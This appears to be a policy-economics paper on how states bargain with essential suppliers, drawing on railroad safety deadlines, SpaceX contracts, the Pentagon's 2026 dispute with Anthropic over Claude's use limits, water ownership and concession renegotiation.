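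Passenger railroads followed. Amtrak, the national passenger company, runs most of its routes on other companies' track. It told senators that it would suspend its national network in mid-December but keep running trains on track it controlled, according to Fox Business' *Amtrak Threatens to Suspend Rail Service*. The board of Metra, which carries more than 70 million passengers a year around Chicago, voted to shut down on January 1 unless Congress moved the deadline.

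The American Chemistry Council, which lobbies for chemical makers that ship by rail, forecast in its *Assessment of the Economic and Social Impacts of the Failure of Congress* (2015) that one month without rail service would take 2.6 percentage points off economic growth in the first quarter of 2016 and put nearly 700,000 jobs at risk. The council's *New Report Finds Immediate Congressional Action Is Needed To Prevent Economic Crisis* put the total loss at $30 billion.

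For these figures, the Council relied on statements from one large railroad and assumed that 80 percent of freight volume would stop or be disrupted for a month. Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern had proposed to stop only toxic chemical shipments and passenger trains, so the loss would probably have been much smaller. The Council also had no reason to understate its members' dependence on rail, just as the Pentagon had no reason to understate its need for Grok in the Southaven case.

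The administration resisted at first. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx told reporters on September 29 that "we have to enforce against it absent some congressional action," according to Roll Call's *Railroad Shutoff Threats Complicate Train Technology Deadline*. Sarah Feinberg, the acting head of the Federal Railroad Administration, would not tell senators how long an extension she wanted. Her agency had announced in August that it would enforce the law from January 1, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation per day.

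Congress gave way at the end of October, when the House and then the Senate passed an extension in a bill that also kept the federal highway fund from expiring that week (WHYY, *Congress extends Positive Train Control deadline and the Highway Trust Fund's insolvency*, 2015). Every railroad got three more years and could apply to the regulator for up to two more. On December 29, 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was in operation on all 57,536 miles that required it.

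### Why the threat was believable

The railroads were not threatening to quit over the price. The large freight companies took in $76.5 billion in 2014 and could afford $9 billion spread over a decade. None of the four largest named funding as an obstacle when GAO interviewed them. Unlike Britain's Thames Water, they were in little danger of being bankrupted by a penalty.

The toxic chemical traffic that the railroads threatened to give up was worth little to them. American railroads moved about 75,000 carloads of these chemicals a year, out of 30.2 million carloads of all freight. At about $4,700 a carload, the average revenue for chemicals, this traffic brought in roughly $350 million a year, less than half of one percent of the large railroads' revenue. The public would have lost far more. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Railroads, Shippers, Labor, and Retailers Agree that the Positive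 Train Control Deadline* (2015), water utilities warned that even a brief gap in deliveries of disinfectant could cause a public health disaster. A state is in the weakest position when, as here, the supplier would lose little by stopping a service (a small quasi-rent) and the public would lose a lot (a large interruption loss).

Dropping the two kinds of traffic would also have ended the railroads' legal trouble, because the requirement applied only to lines that carried them. Squires called dropping this traffic the "only complete solution." If they kept carrying it, the regulator's guidelines set a fine of $15,000 a day for each unequipped locomotive run on a line that required the system. If Union Pacific ran 1,000 such locomotives a day, the fines could reach $15 million a day, or about $5.5 billion a year. The regulator could have charged less, but the companies had no assurance that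 it would.

Railroads that ran without the system risked more than fines. After a crash, victims could argue that a railroad was automatically negligent for running without it, and the railroads said their insurance would not cover an accident that happened while they were knowingly breaking a safety law. Thune added that federal law protects railroad workers who refuse orders that violate safety rules, so crews might have refused to run the trains.

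Freight railroads are common carriers, so the law requires them to carry any cargo on reasonable request, even if it is unprofitable. Norfolk Southern argued that a request is not reasonable if fulfilling it breaks the law. The chairman of the Surface Transportation Board told Thune that the duty "is not absolute" and that he could not predict how the board would rule. His answer made the threat to stop service more believable, because the state could no longer be sure that stopping was illegal.

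The warnings from public agencies are harder to dismiss as a bargaining tactic, because these agencies had no shareholders to protect. VRE (2015), a commuter line in northern Virginia that belongs to local governments, told the Senate that it would start preparing to cease service if the deadline was still in place on November 1. It cited penalties, uninsured liability and the chance that the freight companies whose track it used would turn its trains away. However, many public agencies also wanted an extension because they lacked the money to finish on time.

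A rough calculation shows that Congress had reason to give way even if it thought the threat was probably a bluff. Accident investigators counted 300 deaths over 46 years that the system would have prevented, or six to seven a year, so a three-year delay would lead to about 20 deaths. At $10 million a life, about the value American regulators use, and doubled to allow for injuries and damage, the delay would cost the public $400 million. If a stoppage would cost $30 billion, as the Council estimated, refusing the delay was justified only if the chance of a stoppage was below 1.3 percent. If the true loss was a tenth of that, the limit rises to 13 percent, so Congress would still have had to be fairly sure the threat was a bluff.

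### Whether the railroads could have met the deadline

Some critics thought the railroads had stalled and then used the public's dependence to escape the consequences. In *Safety gets delayed (again)*, the workplace safety columnist Johnson (2015) called this "safety brinksmanship" and compared it to employers who answer a fine by threatening to close the plant. Some evidence supports this view. The industry spent $316 million on lobbying after the 2008 law, according to a Washington Post count cited in ASIS International's *A Deadline Derailment*, though the total may include lobbying on other subjects. The freight railroads' association also sued the regulator over which lines could be exempt. The regulator settled and changed its rules, and the mileage that needed the system fell from about 70,000 to about 60,000.

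A few railroads did stay on schedule. SEPTA, the Philadelphia region's transit agency, had spent $239 million on the system by May 2015 and put off other projects to do so. Five of the 29 railroads that GAO interviewed expected to have the system working on their own tracks by the deadline. BNSF had finished 2,389 locomotives and Union Pacific none, though both were installing the same technology. That gap suggests a difference in effort but overstates it, because Union Pacific had partly equipped 70 percent of its locomotives.

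GAO's audits support the railroads' main claim, that they could not meet the deadline. GAO (2010) urged the regulator to study how likely the railroads were to meet it. In 2013, GAO found that only one of the four largest freight railroads still expected to do so. By September 2015, 20 of the 29 railroads in its review expected to finish between one and five years late, and three could not give a date.

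The auditors attributed the delays more to technology than to money. A working system has more than 20 major components, many of them new, and the railroads had to make them work together across companies because they constantly run trains on one another's track. One railroad had 260 others using its lines and had to decide which of them needed the equipment. The freight railroads had expected the central server for the main system in 2014, but it was still in testing a year later. One small railroad found thousands of software defects. Four of the five railroads that expected to be on time were using other, mostly older, types of system.

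Government agencies added to the delay. Union Pacific, BNSF and the other railroads needed thousands of radio poles beside the track, and in 2013 the Federal Communications Commission halted construction for about a year while it worked out how to review their effect on historic and tribal sites. Squires presented this as an obstacle the government had put in the railroads' way. But GAO reported that the railroads had by then put up about 10,000 poles without the legally required reviews, so they were partly to blame.

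So the railroads probably could not have finished in 2015, even if some could have finished sooner than they did. Congress had a less drastic solution well before the threats. In 2013 GAO recommended extending the deadline for individual railroads. In April 2014 the Transportation Department asked for the power to do this based on each railroad's progress, and to impose other safety measures in the meantime. In July 2015 the Senate passed a version in which the secretary would approve each railroad's schedule, with installation no later than 2018.

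After the shutdown warnings, Congress gave all railroads the same three-year extension without first judging their individual progress. The four largest freight companies had told GAO that they preferred a blanket extension. Several railroads had also said that their schedules would not change whether or not Congress moved the date. If so, the threat won them protection from fines and lawsuits for work that would have taken the same time anyway. Dependence on their service gave the railroads more influence over what replaced the deadline, though it did not make the deadline impossible to meet.

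Poor information also weakened the state's position. GAO found that the regulator could not properly track each railroad's progress, because the annual reports it collected often left out the companies' difficulties. The regulator did not set up a task force to gather better data until May 2015, seven months before the deadline. If officials had known years earlier which railroads were behind and why, they could have pressed the slow ones while there was still time.

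### The Safety Appliance Act of 1893

American railroads had won extra time for safety equipment before. In the late nineteenth century, workers joined freight cars by standing between them and guiding a metal link into place as the cars met, and stopped trains by climbing along the roofs to turn hand brakes. In 1893, one in nine trainmen was injured at work and one in 115 died, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993). The railroads generally opposed regulation because of its cost and because they expected it to make them less efficient.

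The U.S. Congress's *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, enacted in March 1893, required trains in interstate traffic to have automatic couplers, and enough power brakes for the engineer to control their speed, by January 1, 1898. Each violation carried a $100 penalty. Unlike the 2008 law, the Act let a regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, extend the deadline "upon full hearing and for good cause." A worker injured by an unequipped train could sue the railroad even if he had known of the danger.

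The railroads asked for more time, and in December 1897 the Commission gave them two years on condition that they report on their equipment every six months (the government's Monthly Catalog, *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2*). When the two years ran out, they asked for another year. The Commission allowed seven months (Monthly Catalog, *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time*), and the requirements took full effect on August 1, 1900.

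McDonald gives yearly figures for deaths and injuries in coupling accidents. Dividing them by the number of trainmen gives these rates:

| Year | Stage | Killed per 1,000 trainmen | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | Congress passes the Act | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1897 | Last year before the original deadline | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1900 | Final deadline passes in August | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1902 | Two years of full enforcement | 0.63 | 10.9 |
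| 1908 | Eight years of full enforcement | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Much of the improvement came before the law took full effect, presumably because the railroads were already replacing couplers to meet it. A general improvement in safety does not explain this well, because trainmen's work was becoming more dangerous overall. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* reports that the death rate among American trainmen from all causes rose from 6.45 to 7.35 per thousand between 1895 and 1901, while the rate from coupling fell from 1.20 to 0.78, close to the British rate of 0.74. The coupling death rate rose again to about 1.06 per thousand in 1904, although better reporting may account for some of the rise. Injuries fell more than deaths did, and more steadily.

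About 470 trainmen died while coupling cars during the extensions, from January 1898 to July 1900. If the railroads had met the original deadline and immediately reached the average death rate of 1901 to 1908, about 90 fewer would have died. At the 1902 rate, about 180 fewer would have died.

### Why the railroads won time but not repeal

In both cases the railroads eventually did what the state had asked. They were two years and seven months late with the couplers and five years late with the train control system, but neither the Commission nor Congress dropped the requirement. Thune, who led the push for an extension in 2015, said the debate over whether the system was needed was "long over."

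In the earlier example, suppose the rule is worth $0.2 billion a year for five years and the supplier cannot comply for the first two. With no quick substitute for the service, enforcing the rule now gains $1 billion at an expected loss of $2 billion. Dropping the rule gains nothing. Waiting two years gives up $0.4 billion of the benefit and keeps $0.6 billion. If the supplier can comply by then, the chance that it stops the service may fall to 2 percent, for an expected loss of $0.2 billion. Waiting would then leave the public $0.4 billion better off than dropping the rule and $1.4 billion better off than enforcing it now.

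This works only if a stoppage becomes less likely over time, which compliance helps to bring about. By late 2015 the freight railroads had spent about $6 billion of an expected $10 billion on train control. They could not recover that money by abandoning the project, so each year they had less to save by refusing. They also could not plausibly have asked for a third grace period by claiming that the technology did not exist. In November 2015 Feinberg had told them not to aim for 2020 or assume that Congress would "provide another extension."

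Delay still favors the supplier, which keeps the use of its money for longer while the public bears the risk. At the accident investigators' rate, five years without train control would have led to up to 33 deaths, though the true figure should be lower because railroads switched the system on in stages. The public also paid part of the bill through about $3.4 billion in Transportation Department grants and loans, including a loan of nearly $1 billion for New York's commuter railroads. The 10,000 miles that dropped out of the requirement were a permanent concession.

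How much a state loses depends partly on how it writes the deadline. The 2008 law put every railroad in violation on the same day, so if one had stopped, no compliant railroad could have taken over its traffic. Setting a separate date for each line would have shortened any interruption, because other routes would have stayed open when one shut down. It would also have let the regulator fine a slow railroad without facing a threat from all of them at once.

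Under the 1893 Act, a railroad that had fitted enough of its own trains with power brakes could refuse other railroads' cars if they lacked compatible brakes. A railroad that fell behind therefore risked losing business from its neighbors. In 2015, by contrast, railroads had an incentive not to go first. The freight railroads' association worried that, with individual deadlines, the first company to switch on train control would suffer early problems while its rivals ran normally, and it gave this as a reason to extend the deadline for everyone.

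## Whether the state can replace the supplier

In 2015 Congress had nobody else to carry chlorine or commuters if the railroads stopped on January 1. A government with another supplier ready is in a stronger position, and can even end the contract itself. Two American disputes help show how much difference this makes. In 2025 President Trump suggested ending the government's contracts with SpaceX, but his officials found that the government needed most of them. In 2026 the Pentagon expelled Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and replaced it in about seven months.

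The dispute with SpaceX was political, and in the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was pressing the company to relax limits it had set on the use of its own model. Both cases are evidence of how well a state can manage without a supplier, but neither began with a safety rule or shows a safety demand succeeding.

### SpaceX's contracts

In June 2025, before SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk attacked Trump's budget bill, and Trump wrote online that the easiest way to save billions was to end Musk's subsidies and contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft "immediately," according to Breaking Defense's *Amid Trump, Musk blowup, canceling SpaceX contracts could cripple DoD launch program*. NASA relied on Dragon to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, and no other American craft could do the job at the time because Boeing's Starliner had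 returned from its 2024 test flight without its crew. Musk withdrew the threat within hours.

The Pentagon depended on SpaceX too. The company made 138 of the 145 American launches in 2024. For the most important military satellites, the Space Force could choose between SpaceX and United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Boeing. ULA's new Vulcan rocket was certified only in March 2025, after years of delay, and had not yet flown a military mission. The Space Force had already moved two GPS satellites from Vulcan to SpaceX's Falcon 9, and SpaceX launched the second after a record turnaround of three months. So although the government could move launches to SpaceX within months, replacing SpaceX would have taken years.

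Officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were essential to the Defense Department and NASA, according to Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal.

A supplier that is too important to drop may still be possible to regulate. Suppose that losing SpaceX's launches would cost the public $10 billion before rivals caught up. Canceling its contracts would make that loss certain, while a new rule would cause it only if SpaceX stopped launching rather than comply. If officials put that chance at 2 percent, the expected loss is $0.2 billion, and they can insist on any rule worth more than that. SpaceX also had a lot to lose by stopping. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned it 28 future missions worth about $5.9 billion, compared with 19 missions for ULA and seven for Blue Origin. The review shows that the government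 could no longer press SpaceX by threatening to buy elsewhere. It could still use fines and the federal licenses that every commercial launch needs, among other means.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI complicates any government attempt to discipline xAI over its chatbot, Grok. Grok has several rivals, but the government also needs SpaceX for launches. SpaceX could make those launches depend on how the government treats Grok, though that would risk billions in launch income to protect its far smaller Pentagon contract for Grok.

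### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with the AI developers Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million over two years.

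That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, that the Pentagon had many other vendors. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits.

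The threat to expel a supplier makes sense if the state can do without it, but the threat to compel one makes sense if the state needs it.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

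Within hours of the Pentagon expelling Anthropic as a supplier, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, according to Scientific American. OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms but, after a backlash, added limits on surveillance. The Pentagon therefore ended up with a version of one of the limits over which it had expelled Anthropic.

### The argument over who controls the model

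The Pentagon argued that it is dangerous to depend on a vendor that reserves a say over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations." In a later declaration he wrote that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the military to call them in real time for any exception to the two limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. In a statement carried by Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command." Outside the government, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that courts may review national security claims but argues that a vendor's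 control over lawful uses creates real uncertainty for commanders.

Amodei replied that Claude could not yet be trusted with autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He said the limits covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. He told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

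Much of the case concerned whether Anthropic could interrupt the service. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and cannot see what users type. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government then argued more narrowly that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, was not persuaded. She pointed out that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as the only basis for its argument.

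Two of the three appeals judges in Washington gave that distrust more weight. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The models that replaced Claude might not either, so his point supports the label only when combined with distrust of Anthropic itself.

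### The rulings

Hegseth had labeled Anthropic under two laws, and each label went to a different court.

On March 26 Lin suspended the measures challenged in California, including the president's order and the ban on contractors, but left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers by lawful means. On April 8 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second label, which is based on a 2018 law on federal purchasing security. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of wartime supply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

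Lin issued her final ruling on August 27. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found the label unlawful under the statute. She noted that on March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael had emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here." The government had also kept discussing cooperation on Anthropic's newer Mythos model. A week after the ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

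On September 25 the Washington court upheld the second label by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's presence in its systems as a risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

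If both rulings stand, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it may not order contractors to stop all other business with Anthropic. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic. The company told the court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, at least 20 times as much. Most of the state's bargaining power therefore came from the threat to Anthropic's business with other customers, and Lin struck down that part of the measures.

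### How long the switch took

The Pentagon signed a replacement for Claude within hours, but installing it took much longer. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites reports that the Pentagon was still using Claude in the Iran war after the ban. On March 17 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations to another model, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

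The Pentagon had given its units 180 days from early March, so the deadline fell at the start of September. On September 10 Michael said about 90 percent of the work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all the work on Maven, Palantir's system for analyzing intelligence data, had moved "months ago." By early October the BBC was reporting that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, in an article Prensa Libre republished as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The move took a little over seven months, about a month longer than Trump and Hegseth had allowed.

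Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model," although it had signed agreements with three of Anthropic's rivals the previous July. Before those rivals could replace Anthropic, the Pentagon still had to get their models running on classified systems and move the work across. The portal that gives military staff general access to AI offered only Google's Gemini until August 31, when *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the arrival of two more. The number of rivals with contracts is therefore a poor guide to how soon a state can switch. Officials who want a usable alternative have to pay to keep a second supplier's product installed.

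The available evidence on how much quality the Pentagon lost by replacing Claude comes from people with an interest in the answer. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the government's systems, which did not allow AI agents or access to email, so the remark does not measure the loss of Claude.

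### Why the handover mattered

A seven-month search for a substitute would have been a serious weakness if Claude had gone dark on the first day. It did not, because the old supplier stayed in place while the new ones moved in. The interruption loss can be written to include this:

*L* = *d* × (*T* − *H*).

Here *d* is the daily loss, *T* is the wait in days for a substitute, and *H* is the number of days the old supplier keeps serving after the break. If *H* is at least *T*, nothing is lost.

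In the earlier example, a 200-day wait for a substitute made the government withdraw a safety rule worth $1 billion. With a 180-day handover, *L* falls from $10 billion to $1 billion and the expected loss falls from $2 billion to $0.2 billion, so the government keeps the rule. A handover period can protect the state as effectively as a ready rival can, if the supplier honors it.

The state's main protection against Anthropic withdrawing was that the military held a working copy of the model, which the company could not switch off. Trump had also threatened criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful, and Amodei had already offered to help. SpaceX, by contrast, has to fly each mission of its Dragon spacecraft, so Musk could plausibly threaten to stop at once. An AI developer whose customers reach its model through its own servers is in a position closer to SpaceX's.

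| | SpaceX, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals** | One for critical military launches, running years late; no American one for astronauts | Three under Pentagon agreement, none ready to take over Claude's classified work |
| **Time to switch** | Probably years | About seven months |
| **Could the supplier stop at once?** | Yes | No, for models already installed |
| **Who bore the cost** | Neither side, because both withdrew their threats | Anthropic, contractors that used Claude, and the Pentagon units that had to move |

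Contractors also face losses. Trade associations told the California court that the measures had led to canceled contracts and frozen partnerships, and that their members would have to redesign products to keep their military work. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the risk of dealing with it.

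The Pentagon has described its options differently in different disputes. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. By June, in the Southaven lawsuit, the Pentagon's AI chief was saying that only four proprietary models were suitable, including Grok. The Anthropic case is better evidence for judging such claims, because it shows that the military could move all its work from one leading model to others in about seven months, during a war. If a court is told that the country can't do without Grok, it can ask why replacing Grok would take longer.

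The Pentagon had a replacement for Anthropic but still did not get what it had asked for, because Anthropic kept its two limits. A state with good alternatives can easily leave a supplier, but the supplier will give in only if losing the state's business would be worse for it than accepting the demand. Anthropic had many other customers, and it told the court that dropping the limits would undermine its founding purpose. A state that tried to impose a safety measure through its purchasing would face the same problem. It could move its own work to a developer that accepted the measure, but the first developer could keep selling to everyone else without it.

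### Governments that depend on foreign suppliers

Other countries depend on SpaceX's satellite internet network, Starlink, but lack the American government's power over the company. Ukraine uses it for battlefield operations. In March 2025, according to Semafor, the European Union recommended that the bloc develop its own providers, but some Europeans feared that tight regulation would prevent a strong competitor from emerging.

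The EU had already signed a contract in December 2024 for IRIS², a network of about 290 satellites costing €10.6 billion, with full service planned for 2030. SpaceX had more than 7,000 satellites in orbit a few months later. In 2025 France also led a rescue of the European company Eutelsat and became its largest shareholder. Eutelsat owns OneWeb, the closest existing substitute, which has about 600 satellites. These projects shorten *T*, but only after years of spending. Few disputes would justify the cost of IRIS² on their own, so its value to Europe as a bargaining tool depends on how many disputes it influences over its life.

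A government can act sooner when it loses little each day without the service. Ontario canceled a C$100 million Starlink contract in 2025 in retaliation for American tariffs. The contract would have connected about 15,000 rural homes, which, unlike Ukraine's army, could wait for another provider.

A supplier's home government can also cut off foreign users of AI models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company disabled the models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access. The daily loss was probably modest, because older models and other developers' models remained available, but the notice period *H*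 was close to zero.

Woodward and Rogoyski think that most states cannot replace their AI suppliers by training leading models themselves. The cost of training such a model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the necessary computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, and keep open-weight models in reserve. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so its developer cannot withdraw the copies already in use.

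In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that a state could hold in reserve. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The test measured hacking skill, so it is only a rough guide to how well the model would do a ministry's ordinary work, where the gap may be smaller.

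### Taking the service into public ownership

A government can also replace a private supplier and provide the service itself, as the United States did in part of its power industry with the Tennessee Valley Authority. The best evidence on how this affects the service comes from Victorian waterworks.

In *Who Should Own and Control Urban Water Systems* (2016), Beach, Troesken and Tynan collected records of 323 privately built waterworks in Britain and Ireland, 127 of which local authorities had bought by 1907. They matched 77 of these purchases to yearly death records for districts in England and Wales between 1869 and 1910. Nobody systematically measured bacteria in the water at the time, so they judged water quality by deaths from typhoid fever, which people caught mainly by drinking water contaminated with sewage.

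The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a district's typhoid death rate after its waterworks were bought with the change over the same years in districts whose waterworks did not change owners. This removes the effects of lasting differences between places and of national trends such as better medicine.

The main difficulty is that towns tended to buy their waterworks when typhoid was getting worse. In the ten years before a purchase, the typhoid rate rose by about 2 percent a year relative to other districts. A simple before-and-after comparison shows a fall of only 4 percent, which could easily be chance. After adjusting for the earlier rise, the estimated fall in typhoid deaths is about 19 percent, or 17.5 percent if the difference in logarithms is converted exactly. This fall undid most of the previous decade's increase.

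An epidemic usually subsides by itself, so part of the fall might have happened under private owners too. Controlling for typhoid rates in earlier years lowered the estimate to about 13 percent. The estimate was about 12 percent, and no longer statistically significant, under the assumption that the rise had begun 20 years before the purchase. However, deaths from causes unrelated to water, such as measles, smallpox and violence, showed no clear change, so a general improvement in public health is an unlikely explanation. The evidence supports a real benefit, probably somewhat smaller than the main estimate.

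The delays made the date of a purchase partly accidental, which helped the researchers. They also show how weak a town's outside option could be. Parliament let Birmingham buy its water company in 1851, but the town took another 24 years to do it. Bristol's council tried to buy its water company in 1882 and 1887, but the company is still private. British law prevented towns from competing directly with a private company and allowed forced purchases only in exceptional cases, whereas American cities could build a rival system.

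Troesken and Geddes argue that American companies held back investment because they feared the cities. British companies had much less to fear, yet typhoid still rose in the towns that later bought them out. Beach and colleagues suggest that the companies could not borrow cheaply enough to keep up with growing populations, while public authorities could. Cutler and Miller give a similar explanation for America, though fear of takeover may also have mattered there.

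Public ownership does not always improve a service. Beach and colleagues cite research finding that privatizing water systems in Argentina in the 1990s reduced infant deaths, especially among the poor. They conclude that whether public or private ownership works better depends on the surrounding institutions, and suggest that corruption may explain why private companies did better in Argentina.

### Regulating a supplier that the public owns

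A publicly owned supplier is unlikely to threaten to leave, which removes the danger that *p* measures. But the state then has to enforce its rules against another part of government. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (American Journal of Political Science), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro examined American records of compliance with clean air and drinking water laws. They found that public facilities broke the rules more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalized when they did.

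Part of the explanation is that fines affect public and private utilities differently. Suppose a regulator fines a water utility $5 million. If investors own the utility, the regulator can keep the fine out of customers' bills so that shareholders pay it. If a city owns it, the residents whose water the rule is meant to protect pay the fine, and there may be less money left for repairs. A regulator who expects this has good reason to be lenient, according to a news article, reposted by Architexturez, about the study.

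Teodoro also argues that voters react to higher water rates much as they do to higher taxes, so local politicians put off the increases that would pay for new pipes and treatment plants. Private utilities earn a return on what they invest, so they are more willing to build and to charge poor customers for it. In the model, a private owner can bear a demand up to its quasi-rent, while a public owner is limited by what voters will pay.

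Konisky and Teodoro compare different facilities, so something other than ownership, such as the poverty of the places served, may account for part of the gap. The English study follows the same towns through a change of owner, so it gives stronger evidence of cause. The two findings are compatible. Victorian towns gained because they could borrow to build systems that private owners had neglected, at a time when the national government rarely enforced its own water rules. Modern American utilities mostly have their systems already and must persuade voters to pay for upkeep.

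A government that built its own AI models or data centers to avoid depending on AI companies would face the same conflict of interest, since it would have to inspect, fine or halt a project that its own ministers had ordered. It could reduce the conflict by giving enforcement to a body that does not answer to those ministers. A government that wants to keep ownership but use a private company's money and skill can sign a concession, though governments and companies renegotiate water concessions more often than those in most other industries.

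## What happens to agreed terms after the contract is signed

A concession lets a government keep ownership of a water system or a road while a private company runs it for a fixed number of years, usually 15 to 30. The company collects customers' payments and makes the investments that the contract requires. Governments usually choose the company by auction. Once the contract is awarded, the competition ends and the government deals with one supplier. The two sides often change the terms after that. A change counts as a renegotiation if it is significant and the contract did not provide for it.

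### Why companies bid low and reopen the deal

Suppose a city auctions a 20-year water concession to the company that will charge customers least. An efficient company can run the service for $100 million a year, including a normal profit, and bids that amount. A rival whose costs are $105 million bids $95 million and wins. After losing $20 million over two years, it tells the city that it cannot continue without higher prices.

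The city could refuse and switch to the efficient company. But suppose the disruption, lawsuits and a new auction would cost the public $180 million, or $10 million for each of the 18 years left. The city is then better off accepting any price below $110 million a year than switching. At $109 million a year, the operator ends up $52 million ahead over the 20 years, ignoring interest, and customers pay $152 million more than if the efficient company had won.

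Most concession contracts also give the operator a legal argument for higher prices. Guasch explains that they promise, openly or by implication, that the company will earn a fair return:

*PQ* − *OC* − *T* − *D* = *rK*.

*P* is the price, *Q* here is the quantity sold, *OC* is operating costs, *T* is taxes and *D* is depreciation. *K* is the capital invested and *r* is the rate of return that capital could earn elsewhere. A company that deliberately bids too low makes the left side smaller than the right, and later cites the promise to get the government to restore the balance. The promise should cover only the costs of an efficient operator, but contracts rarely define those costs, and the company knows its own costs far better than the regulator does.

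In 1999 the province of Buenos Aires auctioned a water concession to the highest bidder. Azurix offered $277 million, and the other three bids were $15 million, $10 million and $8 million. Azurix soon asked for new terms, the province refused, and in 2002 the company abandoned the concession.

Mexico gave way in a similar case. In 1996 a consortium bid $1.5 billion for 80 percent of the Northeast Railway, three times the next offer, and then could not raise the money. The government let it buy 55 percent for $700 million instead. The price per share fell by about a third but was still about twice what the next bidder had offered. Mexico may therefore have got a good price, but it gave nobody else the chance to bid for the smaller stake.

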